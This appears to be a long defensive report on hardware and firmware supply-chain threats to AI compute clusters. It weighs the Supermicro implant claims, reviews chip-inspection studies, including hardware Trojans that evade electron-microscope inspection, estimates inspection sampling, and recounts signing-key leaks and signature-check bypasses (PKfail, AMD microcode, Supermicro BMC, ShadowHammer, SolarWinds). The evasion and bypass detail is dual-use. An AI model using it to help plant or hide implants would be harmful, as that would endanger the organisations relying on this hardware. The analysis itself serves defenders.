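|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous testimony | A reason to look | 17 sources | Not needed | Unnamed American experts |
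| Named testimony | A witness with something to lose | None, since FitzPatrick described only a hypothetical attack | Appleboum | An accusing agency, but no witness |
| Photograph | An object that others can try to identify | None of the chip itself | None published | None |
| Specimen with chain of custody | Proof that the object came from the buyer's machine | None | None available to outsiders | Chips are plentiful, but nobody has shown a backdoor in one |
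| Comparison with a known-good unit | Proof that the part doesn't belong there | Only in Supermicro's audit, which found nothing | None published | None published |
| Captured traffic | Evidence of what the implant does | Alleged | Alleged | None |
| Replication by an independent laboratory | Protection against a mistaken or biased first examiner | None | None | None |

The order is rough, since captured traffic could come first if it sets off a monitoring alarm. The traffic doesn't prove an implant, because ordinary malware can send the same data.

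A 1984 case shows what strong evidence of an implant looks like. After the French warned of a similar bug in an embassy teleprinter, American staff removed 11 tons of equipment from the US embassy in Moscow and shipped it home for the NSA to examine. According to the Crypto Museum, the search found implants in 16 IBM typewriters from the embassy and the consulate in Leningrad. The bugs were inside a hollow metal bracket, where only an X-ray could reveal them. Hardly anyone disputes the finding. The NSA had the machines, could compare them with ordinary typewriters of the same model, and later described the case in its own history, *Learning from the Enemy*.

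Comparing a suspect unit with a known-good one is important because ordinary engineering can look malicious. In *hardware implants*, FitzPatrick, writing as securinghw, gave the example of a package containing two pieces of silicon, a small processor and its memory, which an inexperienced observer could easily mistake for an implant. Anti-counterfeiting measures, and tricks for getting around them, can also look malicious, although the motive is profit.

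An IT company unknowingly bought two versions of counterfeit Cisco switches and discovered the problem when a software update stopped them from working. Help Net Security's *Investigation highlights the dangers of using counterfeit Cisco switches* shows one beside a genuine unit, and the counterfeit has port numbers in the wrong shade and misaligned text. The counterfeits used several measures to fool Cisco's security controls, which a hasty examiner could have reported as a backdoor. F-Secure's team concluded in *The Fake Cisco* "with a reasonable level of confidence" that the switches had no backdoors. Even after considerable work on the devices themselves, these specialists did not claim to be certain.

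### How much each piece of evidence should move a reader

Bayes' rule can combine such evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the implant exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the implant doesn't. Multiplying the odds that the implant exists by this ratio gives the updated odds. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds for an implant | Probability |
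|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Anonymous testimony | 5 | 5 to 99 | about 5% |
| The company's denial | 0.3 | 1.5 to 99 | about 1.5% |
| A verified specimen | 1,000 | 1,500 to 99 | about 94% |

Most of the argument about Supermicro concerned the kinds of evidence in the second and third rows, which would only slightly change the view of even a reader who trusts the reporters. The evidence in the fourth row outweighs everything above it.

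The 17 sources get a combined ratio of only 5 because several people who heard the same briefing amount to roughly one source. If the sources were independent and each deserved a 5, the combined ratio would be 5 to the power of 17, or about 760 billion, and the story would be almost certain. Nobody believes that, even leaving aside Apple's denials. The right ratio depends on how many separate observations the 17 had between them, which Bloomberg has never disclosed.

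The ratio of 1,000 depends on the board's chain of custody. If someone produced a board from an unlabeled box with no ownership record, it could well be a hoax or a mistake, and the ratio might drop to 20. The probability would then rise from 1.5% to only about 23%.

Missing evidence also counts. ServeTheHome's *Investigating Implausible Bloomberg Supermicro Stories* stressed that none of the 17 sources seems to have produced a photograph, although the servers supposedly passed through places where cameras were allowed. If a chip present at about thirty companies had a one-in-five chance of staying out of public view until now, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2, since nothing would surface if there were no chip. That would lower the probability of an implant from 1.5% to 0.3%.

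The starting probability depends on the exact claim. One percent might be right for the claim that Apple and Amazon found added chips in 2015. The claim that some Chinese agency has at some time tampered with some American server deserves a far higher one, and Bloomberg's defenders often switch from one claim to the other.

### What a denial is worth under a secrecy order

A denial lowers the probability only if a company that had found an implant would be less likely to issue one than a company that had not. If secrecy orders always forced companies that found implants to deny it, both kinds of company would respond alike, so the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 5%. With a 50% chance of such an order, the ratio would be 0.65 (half of 1 plus half of 0.3) and the probability would fall to about 3%.

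American secrecy orders usually require silence, however, and there is no publicly known case of a court ordering a company to lie. A firm under such an order would probably decline to comment. Apple instead volunteered details, said it was under no gag order, and offered to brief congressional staff. Shareholders could also sue a listed company over a knowingly false statement. Those denials therefore deserve more weight than a "no comment" or a bland sentence from a spokesman. They could still be sincere but wrong if the few people who knew had not told the executives who signed them.

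Official statements are harder to weigh. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the government had left many suspect servers in place to avoid alerting the Chinese. On that account, officials would have denied the story whether or not it was true, so their denials would be almost no evidence either way. But the account also requires that a large secret was kept for over a decade.

The dispute between Nvidia and the Chinese regulator is an extreme case of the same problem. An official in Beijing can assume that Washington could force Nvidia to keep a backdoor secret, so he will give Nvidia's denial a likelihood ratio near 1. An outsider can give the accusation a similar ratio, because China wants its companies to buy Chinese accelerators and so had a motive to accuse Nvidia whether or not the backdoor existed.

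### For and against Bloomberg

Bloomberg's defenders have a reasonable case. The critics did not accuse the reporters of inventing their sources. Former officials were still describing an investigation in 2021, and many of them had no obvious reason to lie. FitzPatrick, who criticized the story, wrote that he was confident there was "some truth to the story" and that the details had become garbled. A state could have carried out the attack, and the companies had plenty to lose by confirming it. Supermicro's shares fell by more than 40% after the story appeared.

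But no one has produced a chip, photograph or document, which is hard to excuse for an object supposedly found at some of the best-equipped companies in the world. The companies' denials were specific and legally risky if false. According to Apple, Bloomberg got checkable details about Apple's servers wrong. Bloomberg also dropped Apple and Amazon from its argument when it had the chance to strengthen it. Schneier also objected in 2018 that there are easier and less obvious ways to put a backdoor into network equipment. An added chip is permanent evidence against whoever made it, while altered firmware can often be erased.

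The account of Apple and Amazon is probably wrong. The broader claim, that American investigators suspected Chinese tampering with Supermicro products and had some basis for it, is much more likely. The tampering may well have been in firmware or updates.

### What would settle each dispute

A single board could settle the Supermicro dispute in Bloomberg's favor if purchase and service records tied it to Apple, Amazon or one of the other companies. Two laboratories, working separately, would compare it with an untouched board and the original design files, and show what the extra part does. Without such a board, the FBI's case file or the report from Amazon's outside examiners would help a lot. The story is harder to disprove now, since the servers from 2015 have presumably been scrapped. The best remaining evidence against it would be testimony from Bloomberg's own sources that traced the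 story to some other incident, such as Apple's infected driver.

The H20 dispute should be easier to settle if the accusation is true. Nvidia sold the chip in large numbers, and a designed-in backdoor would presumably be in every unit, so the regulator could publish a method for making an ordinary H20 accept a remote command and let laboratories in other countries repeat it. The lack of such a demonstration counts against the claim, though less than it would for a part visible on a circuit board, because a competent search might miss a dormant function inside a chip. To rebut the claim, Nvidia could let an independent laboratory read its firmware source code and test the chip for months. The laboratory would probably report something like F-Secure's "reasonable level of confidence," and Chinese officials could still say the laboratory had looked in the wrong place.

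## What inspecting boards and chips can find

An AI lab can examine a new server by weighing it, photographing its boards, X-raying it or measuring how much power it draws. The most thorough method is to strip a chip down to its lowest layer and photograph the circuits with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Nearly all of these methods rely on comparison, so the inspector also needs something to compare the server with, which is often harder to get than the equipment.

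### Looking at boards

Weighing a server will reveal only a heavy addition. A server weighs tens of kilograms, and a chip the size of a grain of rice weighs a few hundredths of a gram, much less than the ordinary difference between two servers of the same model. Weighing might have revealed the smartphone-sized trackers that resellers found in diverted AI servers.

Photographs are more useful because an inspector can compare a picture of the board with a picture of a good one and look for an extra part, a different part number or, as with the counterfeit Cisco switches, misaligned lettering. Factories already do this by machine to catch soldering mistakes. But untampered boards also differ from one another. Manufacturers buy the same kind of small component from several suppliers and may change suppliers in the middle of a production run, so somebody has to explain every mismatch.

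X-rays show what is inside connectors, sockets and chip packages, and the NSA used them to find the bugs in the Moscow typewriters. The equipment has improved a lot since then. According to Mynavi News' *JFEテクノリサーチ、空間分解能0.40μmの3次元X線顕微鏡による非破壊解析サービスを開始* (2026), the Japanese testing company JFE Techno-Research began selling a 3D X-ray service in August 2026 that takes samples up to 300 millimeters across. The company imaged a commercial processor package about 40 millimeters square, without cutting it, and could see wiring no more than 2 micrometers wide where the pieces of silicon join. It wants to examine graphics boards too. If the company's description of its own product is right, such a machine could probably find an unexpected piece of silicon inside an accelerator's package, but it could not find a few extra transistors, which are far smaller than 2 micrometers.

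### The known-good reference

An inspector can best check a chip against its layout file, the drawing from which the foundry makes it, and a board against its design files and parts list. Nvidia and its foundry have the layout of an Nvidia GPU, and the server maker or its contract manufacturer has the board files, but they don't normally give these to customers. Even with the files, an inspector would miss a Trojan added during design, because the chip would match its layout.

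Engineers also compare chips against a "golden chip," a unit accepted as clean. But the surest way to confirm that a chip is clean is to take it apart, and it can't then be used for electrical comparisons.

A large AI lab has thousands of units of the same model, so it can compare them with each other and look for any that differ. This needs no help from the vendor and is well suited to detecting interdiction, because an interceptor alters only the machines he intercepts. It fails if the factory altered every unit, because then no unit differs from the rest.

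### Electrical tests and the small Trojan

Extra circuitry draws power and slows signals slightly, so in principle an inspector can detect it without opening the chip. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) notes that this approach often needs a golden chip, a trusted reference for comparison, and can detect only differences larger than those that manufacturing produces between honest chips. Suppose genuine accelerators of one model draw about 700 watts and vary by 1%, or 7 watts. A Trojan that draws a tenth of a watt would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

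Trojans can be very small. A2, the best-known example, published in 2016, adds two cells to a processor, one capacitor and one logic gate. (Cells are the ready-made blocks of a few transistors from which designers build most digital circuits.) The capacitor gains a little charge when a particular wire switches and loses it when the wire is quiet. Ordinary programs never fill it. An attacker's program can fill it by switching the wire very often, and the Trojan then gives that program the privileges of the operating system. A2 is called an analog Trojan because it depends on a gradually rising voltage rather than on ones and zeros, which makes it hard to find with tests designed for digital logic.

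Trippel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing defense worked against this attack. They proposed that designers surround a chip's most important wires with guard wires, so that a foundry couldn't attach anything to the important wires without leaving a trace. Inspectors could check each guard wire by sending a pulse down it and timing the reflections, a technique foundries already use to find faults. The guard wires add about 1% overhead, but only the chip's designer can add them.

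Instead of measuring a chip, a tester can run programs on it and see whether it misbehaves. This needs no golden chip, but the tests have to set off the Trojan. If the Trojan waits for one particular 64-bit number, trying a billion numbers a second would take up to 585 years to reach it.

In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) try to choose better tests for processors that a customer buys off the shelf, without the design or a golden chip. They reason that a Trojan's designer will pick a rare event as the trigger, such as an unusual combination of memory errors, and that processors with the same instruction set tend to have the same rare events. They identified the rare events in one open-source processor, had a language model write programs to cause them, and ran the programs on two other open-source processors that stood in for purchased chips. The programs caused more than 80%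 of the rarest 5% of events.

That is a good result for a customer with so little information, but Hasan and colleagues worked in simulation, where they could see whether an event had happened inside the processor. The buyer of a real chip sees only its outward behavior and would miss a Trojan that activated and copied a key without changing that behavior. An attacker can also design a Trojan to activate only after several rare events in sequence. The method would also be hard to apply to Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia doesn't fully document their machine instructions.

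### The red team and the blue team

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study that Puschner, Moos and colleagues from Bochum, Germany, presented in 2023, is the most realistic public test of chip inspection. Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and the layout files. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, listed from oldest to newest: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers.

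The red team couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so it altered the layout files instead. The test compares a chip with its file, so it doesn't matter which of the two has changed. The red team made ten changes at random positions in each file. It replaced four logic cells with filler, which made the chip appear to have four extra cells, and swapped six others for cells of a different kind. The blue team had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

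The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which holds the cells, and took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together, lined them up with the layout file and cut out every cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias, tiny vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, in places where the file had only filler. Filler cells only take up space and have no vias. To find replaced cells, the software compared each cell with one chosen as the model for its type.

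| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area photographed (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |

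The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells, which is better than one might expect from the literature on A2. An added cell is visible in the image however little power it draws. Replaced cells were harder to find, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip.

The 517 false alarms were 0.015% of the 3.4 million cells, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* quotes Puschner calling this "a very good rate." It matters more to an inspector that only about one alarm in fifteen was real, on chips that certainly had changes. On an unaltered chip every alarm would be false, and somebody would still have to check them all. Dirt caused some of the alarms. A single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometer chip, and the team expected a clean room and a better microscope to improve the results.

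### Swaps that the pictures don't show

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues used the same images the Bochum team had published to examine whether a better microscope would help. The misses at 28 nanometers could have come from blurry images or from cells that really do look alike. Better equipment would fix only the first problem.

To separate the two, they averaged out the noise. They lined up 50 examples of each type of cell and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then took every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions and scored it by the share of vias that matched. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the vias are in identical places.

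Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart. But the average similarity score was 0.5 at 28 nanometers, compared with about 0.35 to 0.37 in the older generations. Five pairs at 28 nanometers had the maximum score of 1, as did one pair at 90 nanometers and one at 40. The closest pair at 65 nanometers scored 0.97. In most of the near-identical pairs, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other flips it.

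The finding is serious because it includes cells with opposite outputs, and flipping a signal in the right place can reverse a decision. Dorschel and colleagues swapped three cells in a 65-nanometer version of Ibex, an open-source processor design, and two in a 28-nanometer version. After the swap, the circuit that checks whether a program may do something always allowed it. The replacement cells fit the existing wiring, so nothing else in the layout had to move.

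The 2023 red team chose its replacements at random, which a competent attacker would not do, so the 2023 hit rate overestimates what inspectors would find. The 2026 method did better on the old test. It found all 24 replaced cells and cut the false alarms for those cells at 28 nanometers from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometers, it raised them from 6 to more than 5,000, because bright blemishes in those images looked like vias. It also could not reliably tell the five perfect pairs apart, because their via patterns did not differ.

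Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that they never manufactured the altered processors or checked whether electrical tests would find the swaps. Their term "indistinguishable" applies only to these images and techniques. Their Trojan would be easy to notice in use because it would let every program do anything. A Trojan that stayed hidden until its owner needed it would require many more swaps. They expect the problem to get worse in newer chip generations, which seems plausible, but they are extrapolating from a single 28-nanometer cell library.

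They also assumed that the attacker only swaps one standard cell for another, but a foundry can make subtler changes. In 2013 researchers described dopant-level Trojans, which change the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties but leave every shape on the chip as it was. A year later, other researchers showed that an electron microscope can reveal the changed impurities, though Dorschel and colleagues think that imaging the impurities well across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. Trippel and colleagues say that such Trojans give the attacker only limited control.

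A chip's designer can defend against the invisible swaps by leaving out the confusable cells, so that an attacker has no cell to replace with its look-alike. At 28 nanometers this meant excluding nine cell types, which enlarged the Ibex design by 0.013% and slowed it by 0.047%. An AI lab that designs its own accelerator could ask for this, but a lab that buys from Nvidia depends on Nvidia to do it.

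### X-rays instead of a microscope

X-rays can in principle show the inside of a chip without destroying it, and resolution is no longer the main obstacle. In 2024 a group at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometers, using very bright X-rays from a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator. But EPFL's *X-ray world record* explains that the researchers had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometers across. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that collecting the data took 40 hours and that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one.

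Other machines are also getting faster. The U.S. Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) describes a microscope with a resolution below 10 nanometers that makes 3D images 20 times faster than its predecessor. Ordinary laboratories are further behind. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026), put the resolution of commercial tools at 300 nanometers to 1 micrometer. With their own instrument at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, they reached 75 to 80 nanometers on an old 130-nanometer chip. They scanned a patch of roughly 25 by 10 micrometers in just over 10 hours, and thought they could have got a comparable image in under two. Their previous detector had needed 240 hours. They had to thin the chip first, so the method is unsuitable for inspecting a chip that will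 then be used.

The Swiss group says that high-resolution X-ray methods can't yet scan enough material for large-scale chip inspection (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues 2025, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*). The group is working on ways to take fewer measurements by using the regular structure of chips.

### From the test chips to an accelerator

Inspecting an accelerator is a much bigger job than inspecting any chip in these studies. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two large pieces of silicon, or dies, made with a 4-nanometer-class process. The 28-nanometer chip in the Bochum study had about 1.5 million cells, including filler, which suggests roughly ten million transistors. Process names are partly marketing, but the features have shrunk. The channel of a modern transistor, the part that current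 flows through, can be only 15 to 18 atoms wide, according to Cornell researchers in Technology Networks' *High-Resolution 3D Electron Microscopy Reveals “Mouse Bite” Defects in Semiconductors*.

The packaging adds more work. Blackwell has eight stacks of memory beside its two dies, and each stack has at least eight memory dies on top of a logic die. To photograph everything, an inspector would have to separate more than 70 pieces of silicon without ruining any of them. A Trojan in one of the logic dies would be well placed to read the weights.

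The following estimates scale each method up to a single die of 800 square millimeters, about the largest practical size. They assume one machine running continuously at the published speed.

| Method | Finest detail | Time for one 800 mm² die | Is the chip usable afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope from the back, at the Bochum speed for 28 nm | Individual vias at 28 nm | about 3.4 years | No |
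| Laboratory X-ray, Fonseca and colleagues | 75–80 nm | about 3,700 years, or 730 at two hours per patch | No, since it has to be thinned |
| Synchrotron X-ray, Swiss group | 4 nm | about 180,000 years, or 4,600 at one hour per sample | No, since it has to be cut up |

The electron microscope is the only practical choice of the three. Forty microscopes would need about a month, which a state or a large chip company could manage. This estimate is low, because smaller features need finer images, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. At the 2023 rate for 28 nanometers, one die would also produce about 300,000 false alarms, which would take one person 5,000 hours to check at a minute each. The images would still cover only the cell layer, so a change confined to the wiring above could go undetected.

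Trippel and colleagues point out that only part of most chips is critical to security, so inspectors would not need to examine every area with equal care. If they knew which areas checked privileges or handled encryption keys, they could photograph those first. To find out, they would need the designer's help or a long time to reverse-engineer the chip.

### How many units to inspect

The discussion so far concerns a single chip, but a lab may have 100,000. Suppose 10 of them are altered, and the lab inspects a random 1,000 (1%) with a method that never makes a mistake. Each altered chip has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.99^10, or 90.4%. The lab therefore has only a 9.6% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, it would have to inspect a share *f* of the chips such that (1 − *f*)^10 = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 0.259,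 or about 26%.

The number of units needed depends heavily on how many the attacker altered:

| Altered units among 100,000 | Units to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered unit they examine. If they recognize only half, and 10 units are altered, the lab has to inspect about 52% of its units to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognize fewer than about a quarter, even inspecting every unit won't give the lab that chance.

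Inspecting 26% of the units with photographs or a package X-ray is expensive but possible, and the lab can use them afterward. Inspecting the same share with an electron microscope would destroy about 26,000 accelerators, worth nearly $800 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each, before the cost of any microscopes. The lab would then put the other 74,000 units into service uninspected. Destructive inspection is better suited to following up a suspicion. If a cheap test picks out one odd unit, the lab can destroy that one to inspect it, and if it confirms an implant, it would know what to look for in the rest.

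An attacker who chooses where to put an implant breaks the assumption of a random sample. If he knows that the lab inspects new racks, he can put the implant in a spare part that arrives months later. He may also need only one machine, and the lab would then have to inspect 95% of its units for a 95% chance of finding the implant. Tests by outsiders help even less, because a laboratory that buys an accelerator from a dealer and takes it apart cannot find an implant that someone added to a different accelerator on its way to an AI lab. A lab can do better than random sampling by concentrating its inspections on machines with a gap in their chain of custody and on the few that connect the cluster to the outside world.

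If an attacker alters every unit, any single chip, bought anywhere, is enough to expose him. A university or a rival government could spend two years examining it. This is a good reason for a state to avoid tampering with a mass-produced accelerator, or at least to make the change look like a mistake. But inspectors couldn't find such a Trojan by comparing units with each other, because all the units would match. They would need to compare a chip with the layout file from the company that designed it, and this would fail if the Trojan was already in the file.

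## Signed firmware and stolen signing keys

Firmware is much easier to check than the silicon it runs on, because a computer can compare two copies of a firmware file bit by bit in less than a second. Vendors take advantage of this through code signing, in which they attach a cryptographic signature to each update and the device installs only updates with a valid signature. An interceptor who alters the firmware without the vendor's key should therefore fail, but attackers have succeeded by obtaining a key, exploiting mistakes in the signature check, and getting a vendor to sign altered code without noticing.

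### How a device checks an update

The vendor begins by generating two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret and puts the public key, or a short fingerprint of it, in every device it makes. Each update then goes through these steps:

1. The vendor calculates a hash of the finished firmware file, *h* = H(firmware). A hash is a short fingerprint, often 256 or 512 bits long. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can find two files that share one.
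2. The vendor's signing system combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *h*).
3. The vendor publishes the firmware with the signature attached.
4. The device calculates the hash of the file it has received and runs Verify(public key, H(received file), *s*). The result is "valid" only if the file is the one the vendor signed.
5. The device installs the file if the signature is valid. A well-designed device also compares the version number with a stored minimum and rejects anything older, which engineers call rollback protection.

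Many devices also check signatures every time they start. Permanent code in the chip checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Someone who intercepts a server can write to its memory chips directly, without using the update procedure, so only the check at start-up would stop him.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key approved exactly this file. It doesn't identify the person or show that the company meant to approve it.

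A valid signature does not prove that the code is harmless. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) describes a malicious driver that criminals used to try to shut down security software on a customer's network. The attempt failed, and Sophos removed the intruders before they could deploy any ransomware. But the driver's signature was genuine, and no key had been compromised, because Microsoft had signed it through its own program for checking hardware drivers.

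Signed code can also have ordinary bugs. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a program that runs before the operating system and carries a Microsoft signature that most computers accept. A flaw in the program lets an attacker who already has high privileges run unsigned code at start-up. Both authors work for Binarly, which sells firmware scanners and has found many of the known failures.

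A signature covers only the firmware file, not the hardware around it. The NSA's FLUXBABBITT device reached the processor through a test connection after the server started, so a signature on the start-up firmware would not necessarily have stopped it. An attacker can also corrupt data after the checks finish. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who cut a machine-learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory.

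### Stolen and leaked keys

On 24 February 2022 the extortion group LAPSUS$ claimed to have spent about a week inside Nvidia's systems and copied a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed the intrusion but not the amount. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), the group published two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but parts of Windows, including the check on drivers, did not always enforce expiry or revocation. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that a researcher found malware with Nvidia's signature within hours of the first public warning. That September, someone was still using a leaked certificate, after its revocation, to sign another version of a driver that Sophos studied.

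The leak did little direct damage to AI clusters, which mostly run Linux, and the published certificates were not for GPU firmware. But LAPSUS$ also claimed to have firmware, hardware schematics and "everything about Falcon," a security component inside Nvidia's GPUs. If so, the thieves had material that would help anyone looking for flaws in the GPU's own checks.

The leak at MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, was worse because MSI couldn't replace some of the keys. A ransomware group broke into the company in April 2023 and released 1.5 terabytes of its files. Matrosov and Pagani counted four private keys for Intel Boot Guard, affecting 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images, affecting 57 products. A further Intel key affected 14 devices from several manufacturers. Boot Guard checks the first firmware that a computer runs. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its public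 key into the hardware and can't easily change that fingerprint afterwards.

Burning the key into the chip is a sensible defense against interdiction, since an interceptor can't substitute his own. But a leaked signing key then remains valid for the life of the machine, unless the chip has room for several keys, so that the vendor can permanently cancel one and move to the next. A buyer would want to know whether a server has this feature before placing a large order.

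Keys also end up in other companies' products. In 2025 Binarly found two Boot Guard keys in an update package for devices made by Clevo, then 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that depended on them. A leak at one company could therefore expose a lab that has never bought anything from it.

### Test keys in finished products

Firmware companies give their customers sample code with a sample key and expect them to replace the key before selling products. Many customers did not, a failure that Binarly named PKfail.

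The Platform Key is the master key for Secure Boot, which checks the programs that start the operating system. Whoever has the private half can change the list of approved programs. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to much of the industry, had generated test Platform Keys whose certificates contained warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST." Binarly's *PKfail* reports that 22 different untrusted keys shipped in almost 900 device models. Some of the largest device makers were affected, and more than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection contained an untrusted key.

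The mistake went unnoticed for 12 years, from the first affected firmware in May 2012 until Binarly published its findings in July 2024. The danger became much greater in January 2023, when, according to Binarly (2025), source code containing one of the private keys appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. A contract manufacturer's employee had apparently posted it, and only a four-character password protected the key. Anyone who found the file in the next 18 months could have used the key.

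A Platform Key can be replaced, unlike MSI's burned-in keys. CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates responses to software flaws, recommends firmware updates and points to a tool for replacing the test keys, but someone still has to do this on every machine. Binarly found no affected devices among those released in the first months of 2025, so publicity seems to have kept the test keys out of new products, at least.

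Matrosov and Pagani also found a certificate marked "DO NOT TRUST" on the BMCs of some Supermicro servers. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that it guarded its test key as carefully as its production key. Binarly agreed with the first claim but disputed the second. Outsiders can't settle the question by examining the firmware, because it doesn't record how the private key was stored.

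### Mistakes in the check itself

An attacker doesn't need the private key if the device verifies signatures incorrectly. Google researchers found such a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation.

AMD calculated the hash with CMAC, a function that was not designed for this purpose. CMAC uses a secret key, and anyone who has it can construct two different files with the same result. Every processor had to contain the same key to get the same answer, so extracting it from one chip would break the check on all of them. The Google team pointed out that an attacker could read the key out of a chip with an electron microscope, but this was unnecessary because AMD had used the example key printed in a public US standards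 document. With that key, the researchers could make microcode that passed the check without AMD's private signing key.

Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists every generation of AMD's Zen processors as affected by the flaw, from Zen 1 in 2017 to Zen 5. These include the EPYC server processors that many AI servers use as hosts. An attacker needs administrator privileges on the machine to exploit the flaw. *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing, repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks. That is weak reassurance, because the flaw gives an attacker control of the processor beneath every security program.

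Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. The public announcement came in February 2025, 131 days after Google's report, though ASUS had already revealed the flaw in a BIOS release note in January. The fix replaces the hash function. Ubuntu says that a complete fix needs a BIOS update from the server maker, and Binarly (2025) warned that attackers could return systems to a vulnerable state. According to AMD's bulletin, a customer's protected virtual machine can confirm the fix through remote attestation, a signed report of what the machine started with.

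Supermicro's BMCs had a different flaw. According to *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), the BMC checks new firmware using the public key from the firmware it is already running. It reads a table in the uploaded file that lists the regions covered by the signature, hashes those regions, and checks the signature against the hash. An attacker could therefore upload a file whose table pointed to the vendor's genuine content, and the BMC would install other content as well.

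Nvidia's security researchers found the flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Binarly got around the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro fixed both, and Binarly got around those fixes too. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, judged the January 2026 patches sufficient, after more than a year and three rounds of releases. But he criticized Supermicro for keeping the same signing key and for putting the new checks on one product line in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control might bypass them.

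Using the flaw required administrative access to the BMC, which is a real obstacle for a hacker on the internet but probably not for an interceptor, who has the server in hand and can often read the factory password on its label. Ivanov also noticed that one Supermicro board with a root of trust, the component a device relies on to check everything else, verified only the first stage of the BMC's software at start-up, so his altered operating-system code ran unchecked.

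### Updates that the vendor signs and delivers

In 2018 attackers used ASUS's servers to send its customers malicious updates that carried the company's signature. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the operation in January 2019 and named it ShadowHammer. The attackers had altered ASUS Live Update, a program that installs drivers and firmware on ASUS computers. More than 57,000 Kaspersky customers had installed the altered version, and Kaspersky thought the total might exceed a million. The malware did nothing further unless the computer's network hardware address was on a list of roughly 600.

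ShadowHammer matters to an AI lab because of its list of target machines. An attacker who sends an altered product to every customer can reduce the risk of discovery by making the code act only on chosen machines. Suppliers record the network addresses of the servers they ship, so a state that had broken into a supplier's records could compile such a list for one lab. Because the ShadowHammer attackers had added their code to an old ASUS file, researchers suspected that the attackers could submit files to ASUS's signing system but had not stolen the key itself.

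SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Attackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the machines that compiled Orion and replaced one source file with one containing a backdoor during each build. SolarWinds then signed the result in the normal way and began distributing it in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers went on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye found the backdoor that December while investigating a theft of its own tools.

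Better protection for SolarWinds's private key would have made no difference. A customer could have caught the change only with evidence of how SolarWinds built the program. Because the certificate also covered legitimate software, SolarWinds had to re-sign its products before revoking it, and the re-signing took about three months.

| Case | Products or users affected | Time to discovery | Could the vendor revoke the key? |
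|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia certificates | Windows computers that still accepted them; no count | Days, since the thieves published them | Yes, but Windows didn't always enforce it |
| MSI keys | 116 devices for Boot Guard, 57 for image signing | Also public at once | Not the Boot Guard keys |
| PKfail | Almost 900 models | 12 years, or 18 months after the leak | Yes, one machine at a time |
| AMD microcode | Processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 | About 7 years | Not needed; AMD changed the hash function |
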